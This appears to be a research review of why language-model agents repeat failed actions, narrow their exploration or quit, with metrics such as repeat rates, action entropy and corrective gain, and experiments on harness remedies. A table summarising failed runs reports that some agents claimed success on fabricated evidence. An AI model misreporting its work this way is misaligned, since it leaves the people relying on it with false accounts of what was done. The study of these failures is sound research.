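# Narrowed exploration and perseveration in failing language-model agents

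## Agents that keep failing and the two questions about them

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing again. Programmers use such agents to repair software, and researchers have given them office chores, laboratory programs and mechanical puzzles. Agents fail at many of these tasks. Some keep doing what has just failed, and some stop trying.

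An agent trying to fix a bug might find the suspect function, change a condition and run the test, which fails. Its second fix only renames a variable in the first, and the test fails with the same message. Its third fix moves the condition down a line. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes this cycle of near-identical patches, which change trivial details and leave the defect in place. The cycle can go on for a long time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, report a run in which an agent tried 183 times to edit one file, failed every time, and stopped only when it hit its cost limit.

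People who watch an agent fail repeatedly tend to explain its behavior psychologically, because it looks rattled or beaten. A more mundane explanation is that language models tend to continue a text with more of what is already in it. Telling these explanations apart requires being clear about how an agent works and what counts as being stuck.

### The agent loop

An agent needs a model, which takes in text and returns text, and a harness, the program around the model that runs its actions and decides what text it sees next. One attempt at a task from start to finish is a run. A run goes round the same few steps:

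1. The harness puts together a text from its standing instructions, the goal and the transcript, which is the running record of actions and results so far.
2. The model reads all of it and writes the next action, such as a shell command or a call to a tool.
3. The harness carries out the action and collects the result, perhaps a file listing, a test report or an error message.
4. The harness adds the action and the result to the end of the transcript and starts again, unless the model has declared the task finished or the budget has run out.

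Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the last step as

C_{t+1} = C_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

where C_t is the text the model reads at step t, a_t is the action it writes, o_t is the result that comes back, and ⊕ means "add to the end". Most harnesses follow the formula to the letter. A failed action therefore enters the transcript word for word, with its error message directly after it.

One of Gumaan's recorded runs shows how the loop can fail. A very small model (half a billion parameters) had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. It did the conversion at step 1, but at step 2 it called the file-writing tool with a badly formed argument and got an error. It then repeated the exact same call at steps 3 to 6, which used up its budget.

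The model did not change between step 2 and step 6. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another, and the ordinary loop does not change them. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses a simpler version of this loop, in which a model writes a program and, if the program fails, gets up to four chances to repair it. For each repair, the model M reads the problem p, its previous attempt c_{i−1} and the error e_{i−1}, and writes a new attempt, c_i = M(p, c_{i−1}, e_{i−1}). Only the attempt and the error carry an index, because only they change from round to round.

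If only the transcript changes between attempts, a harness that undoes the change should get the same action again. Gumaan tested this with the same small model on 24 tasks by deleting each failed step, so that the model received exactly the same text as before. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of failed actions exactly repeated one that had already failed in the run, compared with 80% when failed steps were deleted. The model in this experiment always chose its most likely continuation. Many deployed agents choose their words partly at random, so the same text can lead to different actions and the effect would be weaker.

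Other things also change during a run, such as files the agent edits and web pages that load, but these changes reach the model only when a result adds them to the transcript. Some harnesses also shorten old parts of the transcript or keep notes from earlier runs, and the model receives the shortened parts and the notes as text too.

An agent's failures persist only in its transcript, whereas the humans and animals in the psychological literature carry bad experiences in their bodies. Nothing in the loop rules out anything like stress or helplessness in a failing agent, but the model would have to reconstruct that state from the text at every step. A failure that leaves no trace in the transcript therefore cannot affect what the agent does next.

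Unmarked failures are common. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, by seven models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the median run, the agent made its decisive mistake at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2, but the command failed silently. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place, and no error appeared until step 23. For those twenty-one steps, the failure was apparent only to someone reading the record afterwards, so any narrowing in the agent's behaviour could not have been a response to failure.

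### Repeating, narrowing and giving up

"Stuck" can describe at least three kinds of behaviour. Perseveration is repeating a response after feedback has shown that it doesn't work. The term is familiar from card-sorting tests, in which a person must find a hidden sorting rule from feedback alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives a language model one of these tests and counts a perseveration error whenever the participant picks the same wrong category again after negative feedback.

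The definition of perseveration depends on feedback. An agent that reruns the same test after every new edit is right to repeat the call, and this is not perseveration. Nor is it perseveration when separate runs make the same mistake. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes five attempts at one bug that all failed after making the same one-line edit without checking it. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports nine failed attempts, across three physics-code tasks, that all replaced a natural logarithm with a base-10 one in a correct routine. The models there were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra, two of the most capable of 2026, so the habit is not limited to weak models. But every attempt started afresh, with no record of the others. The attempts repeated the model's first guess, which can also recur within a single run for reasons unrelated to how often it has failed.

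Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adds another condition. Ye gave agents several sets of interchangeable tools and then, without telling them, changed which set worked. Ye counts a return to the old set as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that set before the change. Otherwise, the agent may still be exploring.

An agent can also repeat a sequence of actions rather than a single one. *MatToolBench* (2026) shows an agent in a file-import window clicking alternately on two neighbouring entries until its budget ran out. The screen at step 49 was identical to the screen at step 45. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, saw similar cycles on a mechanical puzzle, where an agent would try three parts in order and later repeat the sequence, often until it ran out of steps.

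Narrowed exploration means that an agent tries fewer types of action, such as searching, editing or testing, as its failures accumulate. Giving up means that the agent ends or abandons a task while it still has untried actions and budget left.

Any of these can occur without the others. Liu and colleagues describe an agent fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. It searched the code, wrote a test to reproduce the bug and edited several places in the suspect file. At steps 9 and 10 it repeated an edit that had failed. Then it reread the file, changed a different block, ran its test and submitted a correct fix. The agent perseverated briefly, even though it had already tried many kinds of action and went on to try more.

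*CocoaBench* (2026) reports an opposite case. An agent had to solve a nonogram, a picture puzzle with number clues along its edges, and spent all 51 of its turns cropping small strips of the image to read the clues. It kept changing which strip it looked at, so it was not repeating one call, but it did hardly anything else and never began solving the puzzle. Although the run was narrow, it does not show narrowed exploration, which requires an agent to do more kinds of thing before its failures than after them. This agent appears to have been cropping from early on.

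For giving up alone, imagine an agent that reads the bug report, tries one fix, sees the test fail and announces that the problem cannot be solved, with most of its budget unspent. It has repeated nothing, and it has not taken enough steps for a narrowing to show. Zhao and colleagues found that quick endings are common. They marked the point in each failed run after which they saw no successful recovery, and sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did from there:

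| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Quitting and repeating are each the main behavior in a sizeable share of failed runs, but together they account for only a third. The table cannot show how often both occur in the same run, because each run gets a single label. Some agents in the "gave up" row may have had nothing useful left to try.

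Giving up and repetition can occur together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares two unnamed models. Model F mostly gave up, but in 12.4% of its samples it also made an identical call at least three times in a row, and the repetition often seemed to come just before it quit. Model E kept returning to a plan that had already failed. At turn 71 of one run it wrote "I am giving up", but it was stuck in a loop of announcing that it would stop without stopping. By the definition above, Model E had not given up, which is a good reason to classify agents by what they do and to treat what they write about it separately.

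### The two questions

Does failure itself reduce the variety of what agents try? If it does, do the analogies with stress and learned helplessness predict anything we wouldn't expect from plain looping?

Existing studies link repetitive behaviour to failure but do not show that failure causes it. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) finds that unsuccessful runs go through repetitive cycles of action, while successful ones balance exploring, explaining and checking. Liu and colleagues, with 4,000 runs, likewise find more repetition where the agent did not resolve the issue, although their measures did not distinguish successful from failed runs for Claude Sonnet 4, which explored widely in both. An agent may fail because it tries few things, and a hard task may produce both the failure and the repetition. Showing that failure narrows behaviour requires comparing behaviour before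 and after failures within the same run, or running an experiment that varies the failures while holding the task constant.

Failure may even widen an agent's search rather than narrow it. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* also describes agents that drop their approach after one failed attempt and jump to an unrelated one, leaving half-finished fixes across the code. If some agents narrow their search and others widen it, an average over both could show no change.

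An agent can also choose from a narrow range of actions even when it is able to produce better ones. In the *SWE-Trail* case, the collection program monitored for the pattern that had caused the five earlier attempts to fail. When the pattern appeared in a new run, the program had the agent propose eight next actions from the same transcript. One of the eight was to run the relevant tests, which the agent had not been choosing to do, and the run that continued from that action fixed the bug.

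The analogies with stress and learned helplessness should be judged against a baseline of plain looping, in which an agent repeats itself because text already in the transcript makes similar text more likely. Neither analogy requires the model to feel anything. The stress analogy claims that mounting failure affects an agent as pressure affects a person, narrowing its attention and making it fall back on whatever response is already strongest. Learned helplessness is a failure to act where action would help, after exposure to outcomes that action could not change. The analogy claims that an agent whose actions have made no difference will stop trying, even when trying would now work.

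Psychological terms are already common in this literature, mostly as labels. *UltraHorizon* (2025) attributes both looping and the early abandonment of alternatives to "cognitive inertia". *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) uses "failure inertia" for an agent that gets the same tool error again without having taken an effective step to recover. These terms work as descriptions, but a name for repetition predicts only more repetition, which we would already expect from seeing the agent loop. A psychological analogy is useful only if it helps predict when an agent will narrow its exploration or quit in cases where the transcript alone gives no reason to expect it.

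The right fix depends on which account is correct. If stuck agents are merely looping, the harness should keep the failed action out of the transcript so the model can't copy it. If pressure is the cause, removing reminders of failure or of a shrinking budget should widen what the agent tries. If the problem resembles helplessness, an early step where the agent's own action visibly succeeds should help.

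Developers already intervene in stuck runs, but they first have to diagnose the problem. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a second model to classify the agent as stuck or still making progress, based on a digest of its last 24 actions. The second model is instructed to leave the agent alone if there is any sign of progress. Liu and colleagues sent agents a message naming the problem their monitor had detected, and sometimes also rolled the run back. This raised the share of issues resolved by 11.9% on average in a set of 86 persistently troubled cases.

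The same advice does not help every agent, though. Ye told four models to reuse whichever tool had last worked and to switch after a failure. On a scale where 1 means keeping entirely to the working tools after every change, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and when the working set changed to tools that had never worked before, it missed that set more often than without the advice.

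## How repetition and the range of actions are measured

Whether an agent is repeating itself depends on what counts as the same action. The strictest rule requires a character-for-character match. Gumaan uses this rule for the exact repeat rate:

exact repeat rate = (failed actions identical to an earlier failed action in the same run) ÷ (all failed actions)

In the run that got stuck after converting kilometres to miles, the same call failed at steps 2 to 6. The last four of those five failures repeated the first, so the rate is 4/5, or 80%. Because the first failure can't count as a repeat, the rate stays below 100% even for an agent that makes the same failing call forever, and the maximum is lower in short runs.

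The rate's definition does not specify what counts as a failed action. When a test fails, the command has worked but the fix has not, so reruns of the test should not count as repeats. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure, the share of all action strings that recur word for word within a run. This measure does count sensible reruns.

Strict matching also misses repeats with trivial changes, such as when an agent calls `create_event(title='Review', day='Monday')`, gets an error, and swaps the two arguments. The canonical repeat rate catches these by calculating the same fraction after a program has put each call's arguments in a fixed order and removed formatting differences. Gumaan introduced it to check a harness that blocked the model from rewriting a failed call, since the model might have got round the block by reordering the arguments.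 The two rates were equal, so it hadn't.

Neither rate catches an agent that submits the same bad idea in different code. For that, researchers can measure how similar successive fixes are in meaning. An embedding model turns each fix into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. If u and v are the vectors for two successive fixes, their cosine similarity is

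sim(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the fixes have little in common. A high value is hard to interpret because a correct fix often closely resembles a failed one. In Gumaan's tool-calling tasks, the correct call typically differed from the failed one by a single argument name or value. A fairer test would compare the similarity between successive fixes with the similarity between first attempts at the same bug from separate runs. If a fix written after a failure is as close to the failed fix as two independent first attempts are to each other, the failure has hardly changed what the agent writes.

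### Counting kinds of action

Measuring narrowed exploration requires sorting actions into types. Ma and colleagues use six: exploring, modifying, testing, moving between folders, utilities such as version control, and unknown. A text search counts as exploring, whether the agent runs it with a shell command or a special search tool.

The simplest measure of variety is the number of different types in a window of, say, five steps. Action entropy also takes into account how evenly the agent spreads its steps over the types. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, defines it as

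H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of steps that belong to type i. Entropy is 0 bits if every step is of one type and log₂ k bits if the steps fall evenly across k types.

Here is a ten-step run, split in half:

| | Steps 1 to 5 | Steps 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, search, edit, test, edit | edit, test, edit, test, edit |
| Number of types | 4 | 2 |
| Shares | edit 0.4; read, search and test 0.2 each | edit 0.6; test 0.4 |
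| Calculation | 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × (0.2 × 2.32) | 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 |
| Entropy | 1.92 bits | 0.97 bits |

Entropy halves even if all five edits are different and the exact repeat rate is zero. Conversely, if an agent cycles through the same four failing calls, each of a different type, its entropy stays at 2 bits even though it repeats every call.

The numbers depend heavily on the choice of action types. With the six categories above, reading and searching both count as exploring, so the first half of the run has only 1.52 bits and the fall is much smaller. In a more extreme case from Arigbabu's own demonstration, two versions of a study-planning agent, built on different models and software, both scored exactly 2.32 bits because both logged the same five planning stages. The most that five steps can give is 2.32 bits. That maximum rises with the number of steps, so comparisons need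 windows of equal length.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) sorts steps into 13 types based on both the action and its result, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error are different types. This is useful for describing how a run went wrong, but it would distort a test of narrowing, because an agent that only made edits would appear more varied if some of them failed. The types in such a test should describe only what the agent did.

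Entropy also does not depend on the order of actions. Ma and colleagues measure order with a backtrack rate, which is how often a pair of neighbouring steps matches the pair two places earlier. Their pairs also record recent errors and the stage of the run, but the example can be scored in a simplified way, using the actions alone. Steps 1 to 5 contain four different pairs, so the rate is 0. In steps 6 to 10, the pairs alternate between edit–test and test–edit. Every pair that has another two places before it matches that earlier pair, so the rate is 1.

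Another measure is the probability that an agent switches type after a failure:

P(type at step t+1 ≠ type at step t | step t failed)

Suppose the tests at steps 4, 7 and 9 all fail. The agent follows each one with an edit, which is a different type of action, so it switches three times out of three. After its other steps it switches five times out of six. By this measure, the agent is slightly more flexible after a failure, even though it spends the second half of the run alternating between editing and testing. For programming tasks, it makes more sense to treat an edit and its test as one attempt, and to measure how often the agent does something other than another edit and test after an attempt fails. That rate still has to be compared with how often the same agent changes course when nothing has failed.

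### Varied words and varied actions

Entropy over action types is different from entropy over tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An agent that only makes edits but explains each one in new words has high token entropy and zero action entropy. An agent that moves from searching to editing to testing may still have low token entropy, because it can be nearly certain of each word it writes. Corrective gain, the change in a failed action's log-probability once the transcript records the failure, is also calculated from token probabilities.

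Varied text may not even respond to the problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied mostly small models as they learned puzzles and other tasks by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. They found that the models often drifted into reasoning that looked varied but was much the same whatever the task. They call this template collapse, and explain it with a standard identity:

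H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the model's full input before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) measures the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) measures the variety that remains when the input is fixed. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much can be inferred about the input from the reasoning.

For example, suppose a model faces two puzzles equally often. If it picks at random from the same four stock remarks for both puzzles, then H(Z) is 2 bits, H(Z | X) is 2 bits and I(X; Z) is 0. If it instead has two remarks that suit the first puzzle and two others that suit the second, and picks at random from the suitable pair, H(Z) is still 2 bits, but H(Z | X) and I(X; Z) are both 1 bit. Researchers who monitor training usually track something close to H(Z | X), which is higher for the model that ignores the puzzle.

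Mutual information is impractical to compute exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. They have the model write several pieces of reasoning for each input in a batch of P inputs, then calculate how probable each piece is given each input in the batch. The score is the share of pieces that are most probable given the input they were written for. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, the score falls towards chance, 1/P, which is about 1.6% for 64 inputs.

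During training, the matching score fell before the success rate did, while H(Z | X) stayed high. Across training runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a modest correlation with success (+0.39), while the correlations for the entropy measures had the wrong sign (−0.11 to −0.14).

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to inputs on which all of a model's attempts earn nearly the same reward, including those on which every attempt fails. On these inputs, the reward does not favor one attempt over another. Training is then driven by pressures that act the same way on every input, such as the pressure to stay close to the original model. To test this, they divided the inputs into quarters by how much the rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Success and mutual information both fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to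 the quarter with the least.

This result concerns training, which changes a model's weights, and does not show that an agent's reasoning becomes generic during a single run. The matching test could be adapted to check this by collecting what an agent writes after each of many different errors and testing whether the text can be matched to the error that came before it. If matching accuracy fell towards chance as failures accumulated, the agent would have stopped responding to the feedback, even if its wording still varied.

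### Ruling out other causes of a fall

The fall from 1.92 to 0.97 bits in the ten-step run doesn't show that failure narrowed the agent's behaviour. A successful run could start with the same five steps and end with edit, test, edit, test, test, where the last test confirms the fix. The entropy of its second half would also be 0.97 bits. Arigbabu notes that effective agents often start broadly and then concentrate as they gather evidence.

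Low variety is not in itself a sign of trouble. Ma and colleagues analysed 64,380 programming runs by 126 pairings of a model with a harness, of which 119 had enough successes and failures to compare. Successful runs had less varied sequences of actions than failed ones in 106 of these pairings, and more varied sequences in nine. In the last quarter of each run, low variety went with success in 45 pairings and with failure in 46.

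Some of the link between low variety and success probably comes from task difficulty, since easy tasks need fewer steps and leave less room for variety. Task difficulty also distorts comparisons of run length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) finds that failed runs are between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for each of 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks. But when they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Hard tasks take every agent longer and also cause more failures, so failed runs are longer on average when the tasks are pooled.

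The same could happen with entropy or repetition. Comparing runs on the same task helps, but in this study it meant comparing different agents, and the stronger ones may work for longer. Each agent tried each task only once, so it is impossible to compare runs with both the same agent and the same task. A better design would run one agent on the same task many times and compare its failed runs with its successful ones.

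Ma and colleagues divide runs into thirds, but the last third of a 60-step failure covers steps 41 to 60, and a 20-step success ends well before that. It is better to compare both runs at the same step, such as step 15, and to check that they are in the same phase of work, for example that both agents have found the suspect code and begun editing. The comparison should also count the failures each agent has had by then, because a run that eventually succeeds may include a dozen failed tests.

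Some agents explore little from the start. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that one agent built on Claude 3 Opus made its first edit immediately on every task, however complex, while one built on Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9 or 10. Agents that waited longer solved more tasks. A pool of failed runs will therefore contain many runs by agents that always explore little, and their low entropy late in a run may be unrelated to failure. Strong agents also have fixed habits. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examines 143,209 runs and finds that agents with nearly equal success rates work in reproducibly different ways.

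The solution is to measure each agent against itself. One takes the change in entropy from early to late in its failing runs and subtracts the change over the same steps in its matched successful runs:

extra narrowing = (H_late − H_early in failing runs) − (H_late − H_early in successful runs)

In the example, both runs lose 0.95 bits, so the failing run shows no extra narrowing. If the successful run had fallen only to 1.50 bits, the failing run would have lost 0.53 bits more, and failure would be a plausible cause. An experimenter would have to make some actions fail on purpose to confirm this.

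Finally, an agent may narrow because it has used up its options. Once it has read every relevant file, it has little reason to read more, so the entropy of its actions should fall. Allowing for this requires knowing what was still worth trying at each step, which is rarely possible in real software.

### Scoring moves by what was left to try

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a setting where the remaining options are always known. An agent moves one cell at a time around a grid it cannot see in full. Some cells hold tasks, and the agent completes a task by standing on its cell after completing the task's prerequisites. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent cannot guess their order from their names.

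Exploration here means visiting new cells, and exploitation means going back to a task that the agent has already found and can now complete. Which of these is useful depends on the state of the map:

| Found tasks that are ready to complete | Unvisited cells in reach | Useful destinations | Type of error if a move is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Unvisited cells | Exploration |
| The final goal | Yes or no | The goal | Exploitation |
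| Some, but not the goal | No | The ready tasks | Exploitation |
| Some, but not the goal | Yes | Unvisited cells and ready tasks | Both |

The scoring uses only the agent's moves and this map, not its reasoning or probabilities. Entering a new cell or completing a ready task counts as progress and is never an error. A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is always an error. If there is only one useful destination, moving closer to it is never an error.

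The difficulty comes when there are several. If useful destinations lie in every direction, each move brings the agent closer to one of them, and it could pace up and down forever without an error. Park and colleagues therefore calculate a stale score over the stretch of moves since the agent last made progress:

S = c + e + n

The first term, c = (links used) − (cells visited) + 1, counts the closed loops in the agent's path, where a link joins two neighbouring cells. The second, e, adds one each time the agent crosses a link beyond the second crossing. The third, n, does the same for visits to a cell. The allowance of two comes from graph theory, where the best way to explore an unknown network crosses each link at most twice, so an agent can look down a dead end and come back without penalty. When there are several useful destinations, a move that brings the agent closer to one of them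 is an error only if it raises S.

Suppose an agent paces in a corridor of three cells, with useful destinations in both directions:

| Move | Cell | c | e | n | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Top | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

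The first error comes at move 4, when the agent enters the middle cell for the third time. At move 5 it also crosses the upper link for the third time.

Park and colleagues calculate an exploration error rate by dividing exploration errors by the number of steps at which exploring was useful, and an exploitation error rate by dividing exploitation errors by the number at which exploiting was useful. Both denominators depend on the agent's route, so they advise against ranking agents by these rates alone. When exploring and exploiting were both useful, they count a wasted move as both kinds of error, because they cannot tell from the map which one the agent was attempting.

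The metric accounts for used-up options by not penalizing an agent for failing to explore a map it has finished. It is hard to apply to bug fixing, where nobody can list every idea still worth trying. It also measures wasted moves rather than variety. Park and colleagues find that exploration errors, averaged over whole runs, are closely associated with failure, but these averages do not show whether an agent explored badly throughout or got worse. Testing for narrowed exploration would require tracking the error rate through each run as dead ends accumulate.

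## How the record of a failure makes the same action likelier

Language models repeated themselves long before anyone built agents out of them. A model continuing a story could get stuck writing the same sentence over and over, even though it had not failed at anything. Plain looping in an agent's transcript comes from the same tendency.

### Self-reinforcing repetition

Early work on this problem found that each time a sentence appears in the text, the model becomes more likely to write it again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the effect is stronger for sentences that were likely to begin with. This is a problem for a model that always picks its most likely continuation (greedy decoding), because it fills its own context with such sentences. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input raised the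 probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats of a sentence made it much more likely in models of every size tested.

Much of the copying seems to come from induction heads. An attention head is a part of a model that carries information from earlier text into the next prediction. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an induction head as one that matches a prefix and then copies what followed. Suppose a transcript contains the failed call `delete_event(id=12)`, and the model has just written `delete_event(id=` again. The head finds the earlier occurrence of those tokens and raises the probability of the token that came next, which is 12. Once the model has written 12, the match is longer, and the closing bracket becomes more likely too.

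Induction heads help a model learn from examples in its input. Research from 2022 found that they appear abruptly early in training, and that removing them destroys most of this ability. Agents also need to copy some text exactly, such as file paths. But copying becomes a problem when it outweighs everything else. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads dominating the output until the model puts nearly all its probability on the repeated text.

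Researchers still disagree about the root cause of repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training data with explanations based on copying circuits inside the trained network. The two may be connected, since repetitive training data also affects how induction heads, a type of copying circuit, develop. Under either explanation, we would expect agents to repeat themselves even without a failure. Speech models also show repetition without failure. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

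In these experiments, the model had no indication that the repeated text was wrong. In an agent's transcript, an error message directly follows the failed action, and it should make the model less likely to repeat that action. The record of the action should have the opposite effect, and measurement is needed to find out which effect is stronger.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan made this measurement on six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The corrective gain of a failure record is

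G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

where π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes the action a after reading the text C, and o is the error message. Both terms score the same action. If the error message does its job, the action becomes less likely and G is positive. If G is negative, recording the failure has made a repeat more likely.

Log-probabilities are given here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. If a call has a log-probability of −30 nats before the failure and −13 nats after it, the gain is 17 nats.

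Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for managing calendars, contacts, files and the like. Each test item was a snapshot of a run, containing the instructions, the goal and the successful steps so far. The wrong call was the correct one with an error added, such as a missing required argument or a pluralized tool name. Without having the models generate any text, a program calculated the probability each one assigned to the wrong call, both when the record of that call's failure was included and when it was left out.

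The mean gain was −17.38 nats, and it was negative for all six models. That mean corresponds to the record making the failed call about 35 million times more likely. The factor is so large because the probability of a call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The calls were about 17 tokens long, and each token became 2.8 times more likely on average.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. If the models had to pick one of these four, their probability of picking the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, they would have written the failed call, token for token, on none of the items before the failure and on 19% after it.

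| Model | Gain (nats) | Copying term | Meaning term | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact copies after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
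| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

The averages hide a lot of variation between models. Nearly all the exact copies come from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B has the second-largest negative gain but never copied a failed call exactly, because the calls started out so improbable that even after a huge relative increase, another output was still more likely. A negative gain therefore shows that the record of a failure made the same call likelier, but it doesn't measure how often an agent will repeat the call.

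### Copying and meaning

A failure record does two things at once: it puts the text of the call in front of the model, and it reports that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This gives two terms:

copying = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)) − log π(a | C)

meaning = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral))

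The copying term and the meaning term add up to −G. The copying term measures how much more likely the call becomes just because it is in the transcript. The meaning term measures how that likelihood changes when the transcript also shows that the call failed. If the models used the error to avoid repeating the call, the meaning term would be large and negative.

On tool calls, copying averaged 14.50 nats, or 83% of the total. The meaning term averaged 2.84 nats, so the error message made the failed call more likely. Gumaan suggests that this is because error messages often name the tool and the argument again. Padding the neutral message to the length of the error message changed these results little.

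The second environment was program repair, with real error output from the Python interpreter. Gumaan took short programming exercises, broke the correct solutions with a single edit, such as flipping a comparison, and tested three of the models. The mean gain was −73.55 nats, but programs are much longer than tool calls, and the effect per token was again about one nat. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, so the error did discourage the failed program, but far too weakly to offset copying. For SmolLM2-360M, the error's effect was 0.67 nats, against 71.02 for copying.

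Recording a failed call raises the probability of that call much more than that of the correct one. The correct call became more likely by 4.30 nats, because it usually shares most of its tokens with the failed call, but the gap between them moved 13.12 nats in the failed call's favour. In another check, the record showed the failure of a different wrong call. The call being scored was then 13.71 nats less likely than when its own failure was on record, so most of the effect depends on that call's particular text.

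Changing the wording of the error made almost no difference. Gumaan could not distinguish the results of a bare category name, or of a detailed message with a hint about the right argument, from those of the ordinary error. But quoting the failed call a second time inside the message, as many programs do, made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. Recording two identical failures instead of one added 3.33 nats, and recording three added 4.03. A repeat therefore becomes more likely as identical failures accumulate, though the third adds much less than the second.

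### Four remedies

If copying is the main problem, hiding the failed text from the model should work better than explaining the failure. Gumaan tested four remedies.

The first approach is to describe the failure without quoting the call. For example, the harness writes that attempt 1 failed because an argument to `create_event` was badly formatted. This made the failed call 13.22 nats less likely than the ordinary transcript did, removing 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed, without a diagnosis, worked at least as well. So the benefit comes from leaving out the call rather than from the quality of the explanation, though an agent presumably needs the diagnosis to work out a better call.

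The second blocks failed strings as the model writes. The harness lets the model write the failed call up to its last token and blocks only that token, because blocking the first token would also rule out the correct call, which often starts the same way.

Telling the model not to repeat a failed call changed the log-probability of a repeat by +0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The instruction leaves the failed call in the context, so the model can still copy it.

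The fourth deletes the failed step and retries from a clean context.

To see how these work in practice, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely, for up to six steps each, on the 24 tasks mentioned earlier:

| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Exact repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both and told the model not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
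| Described the failure without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both and blocked the failed string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Described the failure and blocked the string | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Blocking cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%. The description roughly halved them, but with so few tasks that drop could be due to chance. Deleting the failed step made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that decodes greedily makes the same mistake when it gets the same text.

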